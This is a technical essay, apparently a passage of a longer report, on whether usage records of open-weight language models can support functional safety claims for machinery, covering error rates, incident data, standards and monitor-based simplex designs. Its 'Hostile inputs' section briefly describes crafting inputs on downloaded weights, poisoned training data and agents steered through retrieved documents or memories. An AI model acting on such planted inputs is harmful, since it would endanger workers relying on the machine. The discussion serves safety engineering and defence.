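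These figures have limits. OpenRouter categorized only about 0.25% of prompts, all from users who had agreed to share data in return for a discount, and it used only the first 1,000 characters of each prompt. The researchers work for OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z. They also can't see the use of models that companies run on their own computers, though they say these models are mostly small.

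That hidden use could be large. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open models and found that those with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for roughly three quarters of downloads from Hugging Face. Some of those copies may already be processing sensor messages in factories. If so, and if the factories recorded how the models performed, those records would be more relevant than any amount of roleplay use.

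### Whether reliability carries over

Recent tests give little support for the argument that a model with a good record at many tasks will probably be good at the next one. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) gave six leading closed models 85 visual problems, such as counting faces or tangled loops. Three people averaged 96%, while the best model, GPT-5.5, solved 9 problems. Claude Fable 5 solved 3, although it was among the strongest models at programming and reasoning.

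Smaller changes, such as rewording a question, can also affect a model's answers. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, nine of them open-weight, on factual and mathematical questions reworded without changing their meaning, with random word choice turned off. Average accuracy usually fell by no more than five percentage points. But for some combinations of model and test, up to 23% of questions switched between right and wrong, and up to 47% had conflicting results across wordings.

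A five-point drop in accuracy can roughly double the failure rate. Qwen3-32B got 5.8% of school maths problems wrong in their original wording and an average of 11.1% wrong across all wordings. Taking the most common answer across the wordings reduced the error rate to 7.6%.

Some of the drop may come from faulty rewordings. Human checkers agreed that 92% to 98% of the pairs, depending on the test, asked exactly the same thing, so a few probably did not. A stricter check did not change the conclusions. The open-weight models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be more consistent.

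The same pattern appeared in medical imaging when *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four systems that answer questions about pathology slides. Rewording the questions had no measurable effect on accuracy, but it changed 8% to 23% of the answers. Two hospitals that word their questions differently could therefore see the same accuracy but get different answers for many of the same patients.

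In *Brittlebench* (2026), changing individual words or adding context lowered accuracy more than rewording did, and rewording sometimes improved the scores of open-weight models. Closed models lost about as much accuracy as open-weight ones, so a builder can't solve the problem by paying for a closed model.

A fixed message format avoids most changes in wording, but a sensor supplier might still release an update that changes "cover open" to "guard raised". Although an engineer would see no difference in meaning, the model would be receiving a reworded question, which the old record would no longer cover.

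### Error rates beside safety targets

Most AI tests measure how hard a problem a model can solve, but a safety function needs a model that never fails an easy one. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people would find easy, grouped into 136 families of four closely related versions. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

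The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and all five reached 100% when allowed repeated tries. But when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and related versions, their scores averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%.

The table sets these single-try results and the earlier ones beside the limits for a safety function that acts on demand.

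| Test | Wrong answers | Within the SIL 1 limit of 10%? | Within the SIL 2 limit of 1%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions, five best models | 2% to 4% | Yes | No |
| Visual problems, three people | 3.9% | Yes | No |
| School maths, Qwen3-32B, original wording | 5.8% | Yes | No |
| School maths, Qwen3-32B, average over all wordings | 11.1% | No | No |
| Visual problems, GPT-5.5 | 89.4% | No | No |

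People also fail more often than SIL 2 allows, which is a good reason to put an interlock on the blade rather than rely on the worker's attention.

For a function that runs continuously, SIL 1 allows one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. A model that answers once a second and is wrong 2% of the time makes 72 mistakes an hour. Even if only one mistake in a million were dangerous, the rate of dangerous failures would be about seven times the limit.

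The exam probably overstates the error rate on ordinary easy tasks, because Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries. But their main comparison used models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and a small open-weight model on a factory computer would probably do worse.

An average error rate also doesn't show where the errors are. A model with a 3% error rate might get every kind of question wrong 3% of the time. Or it might make no errors on most kinds and be wrong half the time on the kinds that make up the remaining 6% of questions. A machine that uses the model for only one kind of question could then have a failure rate of zero or 50%. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) makes a related point about flight software and reactor protection, where a good average gives little reassurance if the results vary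 a lot.

So an exam score, good or bad, doesn't show how a model will handle three sensor readings, and the builder has to test it on those readings. The exam results do suggest avoiding cameras where a simpler sensor would do, because visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text.

### Hostile inputs

The formula for failure-free hours treats every input as a random draw from the same mix as before. But an attacker who wants the blade to keep turning will look for a message that makes the model answer "run", then send it.

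Open weights make it easier to find a message that fools the model, because an attacker can download the model and experiment on it in private. A message that fools one copy should also fool every other copy in the same configuration. Ten million hours without a failure provide very little evidence about this risk, since it may be that nobody tried an attack in that time. The risk may grow as the model becomes more popular, because a successful attack would then work in more places.

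Tse, Galeev and colleagues warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) that hostile content in a model's training data can compromise its safety training. Ordinary use might never reveal this, as with a hidden maintenance mode. They also point out that many products share a few open base models, so one flaw can cause failures in all of them. The publisher can release a corrected version, but each builder has to decide to install it.

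Ladkin and Littlewood note that IEC 61508 already requires engineers to consider security. The sensible approach is to use field history as evidence about accidental failures only and to analyse attacks separately, starting with who can supply text to the model. If the only input comes through a cable from three sensors inside a locked cabinet, an attacker needs a key to the cabinet. Having the model also read workers' handwritten notes would let anyone who can write a note attempt an attack.

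Attackers can target agents in more ways. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites research in which attackers steered agents through documents the agents retrieved or memories they kept. A builder who wants to rely on a record of use has good reason to leave out retrieval and memory.

### Use that nobody checked

Tse and colleagues explain that publishers of open weights can't trace what people do with a model after downloading it. The publishers therefore see almost none of the use or the failures.

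Download counts can't substitute for hours of use. Lambert and Brand explain that Hugging Face counts any request to the servers that hold a model's files. A software company whose automatic tests fetch a model every night adds a download each time, while a manufacturer that downloads it once and copies it to 1,000 machines adds only one. The models in their study had passed 2 billion downloads by March 2026, but nobody can convert that total into hours.

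Lambert and Brand find that downloads agree well with other signs of popularity, so downloads are useful for the comparison they wanted to make between Qwen and Llama.

Hosting services record much more. OpenRouter logs the time of each request, the model, the provider, the number of tokens and whether the user cancelled. These logs document use well, but they don't show whether the answers were right. Aubakirova and colleagues never saw the text of the requests or answers. Li and colleagues, who also studied hosted open-weight models, withheld some raw counts because the logs contained sensitive customer information.

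The user often doesn't notice a mistake either. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an out-of-date procedure. The model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. Each part of the system seems to have worked, so the technician has no reason to report anything.

In other cases, people notice the failure and correct it. A worker who sees the blade start to move with the cover up will press the stop button and carry on working, and the log will show a normal stop. Ladkin and Littlewood require a record of failures that are masked by other events, as this one is.

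They would also count failures that did no harm. In their example, a sensor in a chemical plant reports a sudden rise in temperature, which should open a relief valve. If the reading was a glitch, a valve that stayed shut did no harm, but it still failed and might stay shut again when the temperature really rises.

Missed failures weaken a claim by an amount that is easy to calculate. If people notice only a fraction q of the failures, n hours with no reported failure support an upper limit of:

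3 / (q × n)

at 95% confidence, assuming that each failure has the same chance of being noticed. Three million clean hours support a limit of one failure per million hours if people notice every failure. If they notice half, the limit is one per 500,000 hours. If they notice one in ten, it is one per 100,000, and a record that seemed good enough for SIL 2 supports only SIL 1. For people who chat with a model or use it to write code, nobody knows what q is.

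### Incident reports

Collections of AI incidents contain failures but not the amount of use that produced them. For example, an Air Canada chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, and the case became public because of a legal dispute. The case doesn't show how many other customers asked about fares or how many got a correct answer, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it.

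Three kinds of incident record might seem useful for a safety claim about a model, and each lacks a denominator:

| Record | What it contains | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Public reports of harm involving AI, largely from news coverage | Number of systems in use and requests they handled |
| Medical device reports to the FDA | Deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions | Number of devices in use and how often people used them |
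| Serious-incident reports under the EU's AI Act | Serious harm involving high-risk AI systems | Hours of operation without an incident |

The failure counts are incomplete as well. Journalists write about failures that interest readers. The FDA warns against calculating rates from its device reports alone, partly because people don't report every event. The European reporting duty covers serious harm, so a wrong "run" that the cover switch stopped in time would not normally have to be reported. A report may also name only the finished product, and then nobody can add up the failures of one set of weights across several products.

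Pan and colleagues use incident reports only to classify causes and decline to calculate rates from them. Identifying causes is the right use for a machine builder too. If other companies report that a model misreads missing values, the builder can add missing values to its tests without knowing how common the problem is.

Waymo publishes its mileage as well as reporting its crashes, so others can calculate its crash rate. Pan and colleagues call for registries that would publish similar usage data for other AI systems, including how many copies are in service and how many hours of work or tool calls they have completed.

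### What an operators' record would contain

Companies could best address all these problems by building a new record together. Suppose the twenty manufacturers with 500 machines each installed the same frozen configuration and used it only to turn three sensor readings into "run", "slow" or "stop". The inputs would be comparable because the same program would write them all, and each machine's clock would count the hours. The conventional interlock would protect the workers while the record grew.

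Finding the wrong answers is harder. For the main hazard, software can do this by comparing every answer with the position of the cover switch and logging a failure whenever the model answers "run" with the cover up. It logs the failure even if the interlock had already stopped the blade and nobody noticed anything wrong, or if a worker's quick reaction would otherwise have hidden it.

A switch can't check some answers, such as "slow" when the vibration readings suggest a worn bearing. Engineers from outside the companies could review a random sample of these cases before seeing the model's answers. If they found no dangerous mistakes in 3,000 answers, they could claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 are dangerous. Millions of unchecked answers would be weaker evidence. The sample has to cover many machines and times of year, because consecutive answers from one machine are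 nearly identical.

The companies would also need to test the checking software. They could insert false "run" answers into the log, without sending them to the motor, and count how many the software flags. If they insert 300 and the software flags them all, it probably misses fewer than 1 in 100 (again at 95% confidence). This would give them a measured value for q, at least for mistakes like the ones they inserted.

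Each machine would record:

| Item | Why the assessor needs it |
|---|---|
| Hours in service and out of service | To calculate failures per hour |
| Raw sensor readings and the exact message | To replay a failure and separate sensor faults from model faults |
| Number of messages of each kind | To compare the record with a new use |
| The model's answer and the result of the independent check | To find wrong answers that nobody reported |
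| Every manual stop, and every stop by the interlock | To find failures that people or other safeguards masked |
| Description and severity of each failure | To separate dangerous failures from harmless ones |
| False answers inserted and flagged | To measure how well the checking works |
| Configuration checksums at each start-up | To exclude hours from any other version |

The raw readings matter because one fault can hide another. If a sensor fails and the model then gives a wrong answer, an engineer might blame the sensor and leave the event out of the record. Ladkin and Littlewood would let the model's answer count if engineers can reconstruct exactly what the software received. They add that the mix of inputs after such a fault may be unusual, so the companies should list these cases separately.

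A year of recorded answers would fit on a few ordinary hard disks. At one answer per second and 4,000 hours a year, the 10,000 machines would produce 144 billion answers annually, or about 14 terabytes at 100 bytes each.

Confidentiality would be harder, as Li and colleagues' withheld counts suggest, because a factory's logs show when it runs and how often it stops. The companies could keep the raw logs on site and send only totals and failure reports to an independent body with the right to inspect the logs. They would need to agree on this before any failures occurred, since a company that had already had one might want to hide it.

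Ten thousand machines each working 4,000 hours a year would reach the 30 million hours that Annex D of IEC 61508 requires for SIL 2 in nine months, if none failed dangerously. An assessor might still discount the total because, as Pan and colleagues warn, failures in the field often cluster more than the simple formula assumes. If dangerous failures tended to occur in groups of four, for example because one bad batch of sensors affected several machines, a year's 40 million hours without a dangerous failure would count as only about 10 million.

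A manufacturer that joined later could run the model for a few months, without letting it control anything, and count the messages of each kind. It could then use Bishop and Povyakalo's method to adjust the group's failure limit for its own mix of messages.

No group of operators seems to have started a record like this for an open-weight model by December 2026. Waymo's record comes closest among learned systems, but one company drove all the miles, using many software versions. Oil and gas companies have pooled failure reports and time in service for equipment such as pumps and valves since the 1980s, through a project called OREDA. A group of machine builders could copy much of that bookkeeping, but it would have to add the independent checks itself, because a wrong "run" looks the same in the log as a correct one.

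## Whether the rules for AI leave room for a record of use

Even if the twenty manufacturers kept perfect logs, the total hours they recorded could be of little use under the newest rules for AI. ISO, IEC and the European Union have all started to regulate or standardise AI in safety functions. Their rules use operating data in several ways, but none appears to accept hours of use in place of evidence about how the model was developed and tested.

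### How directly the AI affects safety

In 2024, ISO and IEC published TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety. India's edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), has the same text. A technical report offers guidance and sets no requirements, but IEC has included this report's classification in drafts of the next edition of IEC 61508.

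The classification has two scales. The usage level describes how directly the AI affects the safety function.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example on the blade machine |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, with automatic decisions | The model decides when to cut the power |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automatic decisions | The model looks for signs of a worn cover switch and alerts an engineer |
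| B1 | Development only, for a function that can decide automatically | The model writes code for the interlock |
| B2 | Development only, without automatic decisions | The model suggests test cases for an engineer to review |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | The model tells workers when to clean the blade, which changes how often they lift the cover |
| D | Separated so that it cannot affect the safety function | The model writes maintenance reports on another computer |

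Only level D allows a model to keep learning while in service. Every other level requires training to end before use begins, which suits a frozen set of open weights.

### Which class a model belongs to

The other scale is the technology class, which depends on how well engineers can apply existing safety methods. For class I, the existing functional safety standards are enough. For class II, engineers can fill the gaps in those standards with additional methods, such as extra testing. For class III, no known methods would reduce the risk sufficiently.

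Within one product, the C++ libraries that run a neural network can be class I, while the trained network is more likely to be class II or III. ISO and IEC mention that NVIDIA's TensorRT, which converts trained models into a form that runs efficiently, is certified. A builder can therefore handle much of the surrounding software in the usual way and concentrate on the weights.

ISO and IEC give the example of a warehouse robot with a small vision model, a neural network that estimates from camera images how far away things are. If something is too close, the robot stops. The network is at level A1, because it makes automatic decisions in a safety function, and in class II, because engineers have methods for checking each property that matters. A network that interprets camera images for a car gets the same rating.

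There is no language model among the examples, but the questions ISO and IEC ask about the robot work for one too.

| Question | Warehouse network | General-purpose language model | Language model that reads only three sensor values |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is a correct answer? | The true distance | Often unclear | Whatever the builder's safety rules require |
| Does the new environment resemble the training data? | Engineers can compare the images | Hard to know if the publisher withholds the data | Equally hard to know |
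| Can engineers test the full range of inputs? | They can define the scenes and test a sample | No | Yes, if there are only a million messages |
| Are there reasons for the design choices? | The developer can give them | The publisher may give a few | The publisher may give a few |

A general-purpose language model in a safety function looks like class III. There is a reasonable case for putting the narrow version in class II, although its builder still has to make up for what the publisher leaves out. Engineers choose the relevant properties for each application, so the same weights could be class II in one machine and class III in another.

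### What operating data can do

TR 5469 mentions proven in use only in passing. Engineers already make statistical assumptions about random hardware failures and proven-in-use software, and ISO and IEC call extending these assumptions to AI "a relatively novel approach". They are open to it but point out that statistics cannot guarantee a maximum error rate for a model. Statistics can give a confidence interval, provided that the test data are similar enough to what the model will receive in service. Ladkin and Littlewood set the same condition for other software.

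If nobody can prove a function correct, engineers may derive an acceptable failure rate for it from the target for the whole system, then show by experiment that the function meets that rate. The usual formula for failure-free tests gives how many tests they need.

ISO and IEC also suggest giving rare but dangerous events a larger share of the tests than they have in real use. This is good advice, but it conflicts with IEC's proven-in-use rules, which require events to have the same relative frequency in both uses. Suppose the cover is open in 1% of the blade machine's messages. In 3,000 tests with the normal mix, the cover would be open in 30, and 30 correct answers would show only that the model fails less than about once in 10 such cases. If the cover were open in half the tests, 1,500 correct answers would support a limit of about one failure in 500 such cases. The builder would then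 have to weight the failure rate for each group by the group's share of real use to calculate an overall rate.

Field data become more important after approval, when a system's own incident statistics provide continuing evidence of safety and each incident can become a new test. This reverses the order of a proven-in-use argument, in which the record comes first and helps win approval.

According to ISO and IEC, experience with a technology makes its risks easier to identify, but people may pay less attention to those risks as the technology becomes familiar. That warning applies to anyone who cites a model's popularity as evidence of safety.

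A table of software techniques in TR 5469 describes stateless design as "not appropriate" for AI, without giving a reason. This is puzzling because a frozen model that starts every request with an empty conversation is close to stateless, which is one of its few advantages in a statistical argument. A builder might have to explain this advantage to an assessor who follows the table literally.

### The follow-up standard and the new IEC 61508

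ISO and IEC are writing a more formal successor, the TS 22440 series. BSI, Britain's standards body, says specialists in AI and in functional safety are drafting it together. Part 1 contains the requirements. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, describes it as a document for use with the existing functional safety standards, so a builder would have to meet both.

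ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* contains worked examples and was still a committee draft in 2026. The comment period closed on 11 April, according to its catalogue entry.

Neither BSI nor DIN mentions pre-trained models in its summary, but TR 5469 gives some idea of what to expect. Engineers can verify a trained model by studying it until they understand its behaviour, but this is generally the harder approach and is not yet possible for a large language model. Otherwise they have to judge the model by how its developers built it, which requires good records of the training process and of the training and test data. Apertus, whose developers publish their training data, would have a clear advantage here over a model that comes with only weights and a model card.

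The third edition of IEC 61508, due in early 2027, will refer to these documents. A public draft of part 1 applies the standard to class I software and, together with the additional requirements of TS 22440, to class II software. The sentence that sets this scope does not mention class III software, but a note allows engineers to use SILs for the hardware that runs it.

The public draft of part 3, which IEC circulated in February 2025, is harder to interpret. In its scope, IEC writes that the document applies to class I, then lists classes II and III after a semicolon without another verb. This could mean that part 3 covers all three classes, but it seems more likely that the words "does not apply" are missing before classes II and III. Neither reading fully matches part 1, which accepts class II under conditions and does not accept class III. In its summary of the final draft of part 1,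 IEC mentions a clarification about AI but does not quote it, so builders will need to check the published wording of both parts.

Even in the new edition, a builder can use the proven-in-use route only for software the standard covers. If the draft wording of part 1 is kept, a general-purpose language model in class III could run for a billion hours without a failure and still not qualify. A narrow class II model could in principle use the route if it also met TS 22440.

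A builder might use a good record, shown in test results and logs from the blade machine, to argue that this narrow application belongs in class II rather than class III. ISO and IEC allow statistical evidence in the justification for both classes, even though their table lists no acceptable approach for class III.

### Cars and aircraft

ISO (2024) published ISO/PAS 8800 for AI in road vehicles. Carmakers use it with two other standards, as *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains in a case study of a model that estimates a car battery's remaining charge. ISO 26262 covers faults, and ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies, where a system works as designed but the design is not good enough. For example, a camera may be unable to pick out a pedestrian against a low sun. Functional insufficiencies are the more typical problem for AI, because a model can run exactly as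 designed and still give a dangerous answer.

According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), carmakers derive the AI's safety requirements from the vehicle's functional requirements, the safety requirements that engineers assign to the AI, a definition of its possible inputs, safety analyses, and insufficiencies discovered during operation. Field data therefore count here mainly when something goes wrong, such as a missed pedestrian, which leads to a new requirement. Carmakers do not remove a requirement because the AI has run for a million hours without incident.

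According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), ISO/PAS 8800 shifts the focus of safety work from the program to the data and tools used to create it. This makes sense for a carmaker that trains its own model, but a carmaker that downloads one would need the evidence that the publisher is most likely to withhold.

The same paper criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle has already been converted into an error rate for the AI. There is no agreed way to do this for cars that drive themselves in some conditions but may hand control back to the driver. The conversion is easier for the blade machine, because it has one obvious hazard and one safe response. A builder who doesn't know the permitted error rate can't tell whether 3 million clean hours are enough.

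ISO has begun developing a series of standards on the subject. It registered the first part, which defines the vocabulary, as a new project on 7 October 2026, so the complete series is probably years away.

In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued expanded guidance on machine learning in 2024. The guidance covers only models that stop learning before approval, in systems that assist people or work alongside them. It centres on "learning assurance", which is evidence that the developers managed the data and training properly. An applicant that reuses a trained model has to assess whether the model's intended behaviour, operating conditions and performance suit the new application. DO-178C lets an applicant negotiate credit for service history, but the applicant would still have to satisfy EASA about the training.

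### European machinery law

If the blade machine's builder sells in the European Union, it must comply with the Machinery Regulation from 20 January 2027. *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026) explains how the regulation works together with the EU's AI Act. Homologation is the official approval of a product. Two of the four researchers work for ifm electronic, an industrial sensor maker.

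Under the Machinery Regulation, a safety component with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning needs an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has authorised. The manufacturer can choose among three procedures:

- The notified body examines a sample, and the manufacturer makes sure that every later unit matches it.
- The notified body assesses the manufacturer's entire quality system.
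- The notified body examines each individual unit.

Examining a sample would suit a model with a frozen configuration, because checksums can show that later machines run the same files. None of these procedures starts from hours of use.

Nobody has settled what "self-evolving" means. Locherer and colleagues point out that it could cover any software that learned its behaviour during training, or only software that keeps adapting after installation. Frozen open weights would fit only the broader meaning. The definition also affects whether the AI Act's high-risk duties apply. As adopted in 2024, the Act classifies an AI safety component as high-risk only if the product's own legislation, here the Machinery Regulation, requires a third-party assessment. On the narrower reading, a builder might therefore avoid both assessment by a notified body and the high-risk duties by freezing the model.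 Relying on that reading would be rash for a component that can start a blade while someone's hand is under it.

The duties for high-risk systems include risk management, control of the data, technical documentation, record-keeping and a quality management system. The provider also has to set metrics and probability thresholds that suit the system's intended purpose, then test the system against them. A general claim that the model usually works well does not meet this requirement.

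Access to the training data could be the hardest demand for a builder using open weights. According to Locherer and colleagues, a notified body can examine the datasets and the model, ask for further evidence, and require retraining if it finds shortcomings. The builder can hand over the weights at once, but would need the publisher's help to provide the data. If the notified body required retraining, the model would lose its record of use.

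The Act gives field data a clear role only after a system is sold. Providers of high-risk systems must monitor them in service and use what they learn in risk management. The logs that the twenty manufacturers would keep could meet much of this duty, so building a proven-in-use record might add little cost.

The AI Act's dates are less certain than the Machinery Regulation's. The 2024 text of the Act applies the high-risk duties to safety components in machinery from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying this to 2 August 2028 at the latest, as part of wider changes to the Act. A builder would need to check the amended text for the date and for how the Act now applies alongside the Machinery Regulation.

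### What the publisher owes the builder

The AI Act also has rules, in effect since August 2025, for companies that publish general-purpose models. A publisher normally has to give companies that build on its model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do, including technical details of how to integrate it and information about the training data. This would give a builder a useful start on a safety case.

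Publishers of open-source models are exempt from this duty, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. They must still publish a summary of the training content and have a copyright policy. To qualify for the exemption, they must release the weights under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose licence charges large commercial users, would probably not qualify. A builder could therefore be entitled to more documentation for a model with a restrictive licence than for an open-source one.

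The exemption doesn't extend to the machine. If the finished system is high-risk, its provider has all the usual duties, even if the publisher gave the weights away. The provider must also agree in writing with the suppliers of its AI components on what information and technical help they will give. Suppliers of free open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. It is hard to see how a small machine builder could make such an agreement with a publisher whose model it downloaded without registering.

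### An argument that an assessor can check

Even a builder with good evidence may struggle to get a decision. Normally, a manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard (one the EU has recognised for the purpose) can presume that its product meets the corresponding legal requirements. Locherer and colleagues note that AI has no such standards, that notified bodies have no agreed method for assessing it, and that too few of these bodies may have the right expertise.

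They propose an "efficient assurance argument", a safety case that an outsider can check without testing the whole system again. It divides the main claim, that the system is acceptably safe, into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. For the blade machine, one smaller claim might be that the model answers "stop" to every message in which the cover is open. The assessor can then examine the tests behind that claim separately.

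Monitoring shows whether the claims remain true after installation. In the researchers' example, a system that detects people raises an alarm if it misses somebody in five successive camera frames. A single missed frame may be harmless, but five in a row suggest that something in the safety case is wrong.

Such an alarm is better at revealing clusters of errors than at measuring an error rate. At 30 frames a second, a detector that missed a visible person in 10% of frames would trigger the alarm about once an hour if each miss were independent. With a 1% miss rate, the average wait would be nearly eleven years. In practice, consecutive frames look much alike, so misses tend to cluster and the alarm would sound sooner. A long period without alarms would therefore be decent evidence that such clusters are rare, as long as the logs also recorded how often people were in view.

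Locherer and colleagues also see a problem with fixed tests. An assessor might check a conventional safety sensor by testing whether it detects a black cylinder. A machine-learning system could learn to detect the cylinder, pass the test and still miss people. They suggest that certifiers create representative test data that the developer has never seen. With open weights, the certifier would have to be particularly careful to keep the tests offline, because any test that appears online could end up in the next model's training data.

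Their closest equivalent to a shared record of use is a catalogue of which models perform well on particular tasks in particular environments, along with the known risks. A builder could use it to choose a model and reuse parts of an earlier safety case. This is a more realistic way to learn from other people's experience than adding up their hours of use, because each entry would describe a specific task. The catalogue also favours simple models and small neural networks, which the researchers recommend starting with because engineers understand them better.

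The proposal is untested, since Locherer and colleagues do not take a real component through an assessment. They expect large companies to recover the cost of the tools and methods by reusing them, while smaller ones may lack the money and staff. Monitoring also requires cooperation from the factories that buy the machines, and some may not want a supplier collecting data from their production lines for twenty years.

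## Whether the model needs a safety claim at all

A builder can avoid most of these demands by giving the model no safety function. The model performs the task, while a separate, certified monitor prevents accidents. The model then doesn't need certification, but the monitor has to keep the system safe whatever the model does.

Suppose an open-weight vision-language model steers a vehicle that carries pallets around a warehouse. A worker types "fetch the pallet from bay 14", and the model uses images from the vehicle's camera to choose a direction and a speed. A certified laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest object ahead. A certified speed limiter keeps the vehicle slow enough to stop within that distance and applies the brakes if there is no room left.

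The limiter's rule is simple. If the vehicle takes half a second to react and then slows by 1 metre per second every second, it needs 3 metres to stop from 2 metres per second and 1 metre from 1 metre per second. The rule doesn't depend on what the object is or why the model drove towards it.

### The simplex pattern

Engineers call this design the simplex architecture. Crenshaw (2008) traces it to Lui Sha's 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, describe its three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody has to trust, a simple controller that keeps the system safe, and a monitor that switches control between them. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the purpose is to limit what a learned controller may do, not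 to prove that it is correct.

Nesti and colleagues built two such systems, one for a balancing pendulum and one for a small rover with a camera and a laser distance sensor. A hypervisor kept the neural network apart from the safety functions on the same computer. The safety part also handled the sensors and motors, so a software crash on the network's side could not directly affect the motors. In both systems, switching to the simple controller prevented failures that the neural network would have caused. These were demonstrations, and a safety claim would also need a figure for how often the monitor fails.

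### Decomposition and independence

Carmakers have a formal way to divide safety work between components, called ASIL decomposition. As *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) explains, engineers split one safety requirement into redundant requirements, each of which must achieve the safety goal by itself. Each component can then have a lower ASIL than the original requirement. If the components are not independent enough, they all keep the original level.

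The warehouse vehicle is an extreme case because the monitor takes on the whole requirement. Morikawa and Matsubara call a separate monitor one of the most popular safety measures. The monitor must meet the SIL or ASIL originally assigned to the learned component, and engineers can then treat that component as not safety-related. In ISO and IEC's classification, the model would be at usage level C, since its mistakes affect how often the monitor has to act. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example of a drone with a monitor that blocks unexpectedly large changes of direction, and adds that this may reduce the evidence needed for the AI itself.

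The monitor has to be truly separate from the model, though. Exida's *ISO 26262 independence and related terms* explains that freedom from interference, the property Red Hat claimed for its Linux, covers only failures that spread from one component to another. Independence also rules out a shared cause that makes both fail. For example, the model interferes with the monitor if its computer floods the vehicle's data network and the limiter stops receiving the scanner's readings. A knock that bends the mast holding both the camera and the scanner is a common cause, because it makes both fail.

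*Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) warns that a simplex design does not prove either property or earn a SIL by itself. Engineers still have to examine shared sensors, power supplies, processors, communication, timing and memory. Ahmann also cautions that mixing safety-critical and ordinary software in one system is "not always allowed".

As with the blade machine, a second copy of the model would be a poor monitor because it would share the first copy's faults. According to *GURU* (2026), software faults shared by identical copies are the main common-cause concern in digital nuclear controls.

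### How often the monitor may miss

If the model proposes an unsafe move once per 100 hours and the builder's target is at most one dangerous event per ten million hours, the monitor can miss at most one unsafe move in 100,000.

A vehicle running nonstop would need the monitor about 88 times a year, so the per-hour targets in IEC 61508 apply instead of the per-demand ones. The builder's target is the upper limit for SIL 3. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2021), which adapts the scheme to machine controls, mainly covers functions that act this often or continuously.

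The distinction depends on how likely a hidden fault is to cause harm before someone finds it. If a plant needs an emergency shutdown once in ten years, a hidden fault in the shutdown system will probably do no harm before a technician finds it at the next annual test. But if the warehouse scanner fails without anyone noticing, the model will make an unsafe move about 100 hours later. Nearly every hidden failure will lead to a dangerous event, so the important figure is the monitor's failure rate per hour.

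The table shows how this changes with a better model, assuming the vehicle runs nonstop and a technician tests the monitor once a year.

| Model's unsafe moves | Average number per year | Share the monitor may miss | Hidden breakdowns followed by an unsafe move before the next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 100 hours | 88 | 1 in 100,000 | 99% |
| 1 per 1,000 hours | 9 | 1 in 10,000 | 89% |
| 1 per 10,000 hours | 0.9 | 1 in 1,000 | 33% |
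| 1 per 100,000 hours | 0.09 | 1 in 100 | 4% |

Making the model ten times safer, from one unsafe move per 100 hours to one per 1,000, would prevent only about a tenth of the dangerous events that hidden breakdowns cause. Buying a scanner that tests itself every second and stops the vehicle if a test fails would be much more effective, because even at the original rate, the chance of an unsafe move in any given second is only 1 in 360,000.

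The builder can't use field history to prove that the monitor is good enough. By the basic formula, 95% confidence would require the monitor to catch 300,000 unsafe moves without a miss, and the vehicles would take 30 million hours to produce that many. Without a monitor, the model would need the same 30 million clean hours to support the target. The monitor is still useful because engineers can certify a scanner and a simple rule in the conventional way, through design records, analysis and tests.

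### The job left for field history

The builder still needs evidence that the model makes an unsafe move only about once per 100 hours. Omron's *Do Control Systems That Place Demands On A Safety-Related System* reproduces IEC's summary of the conditions for leaving a control system outside the safety claim. The builder must:

- assume a dangerous failure rate higher than one per 100,000 hours
- show that the control system achieves the assumed rate
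- identify all reasonably foreseeable dangerous failure modes
- keep the control system separate from and independent of every safety-related system

HSE's guidance for major-hazard sites such as chemical plants sets the same limit. It accepts operating experience from a similar application as support for the failure rate, along with reliability analysis and industry data. So field history can count as evidence here, even though the model has no safety certificate. HSE also considers it novel for a learning system to control a process directly, and expects an adequate risk assessment.

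The builder needs a modest amount of evidence. In 3,000 hours, it would expect about 30 unsafe moves. If it counted exactly 30, it could say with 95% confidence that the true rate was between one per 70 hours and one per 148 hours. Ten vehicles that each worked 4,000 hours a year would log 3,000 hours in about four weeks. The builder doesn't need a clean record, because it is measuring a failure rate that it already expects to be fairly high. If it retrains the model, it loses a few weeks of data instead of several years.

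The usual conditions still apply, but errors matter less. If the vehicles move to a busier warehouse and the model makes twice as many unsafe moves, a margin of two in the monitor's design can cover the increase. The builder should count unsafe moves from a sample of video as well as from the scanner's log, because the log omits anything the scanner missed.

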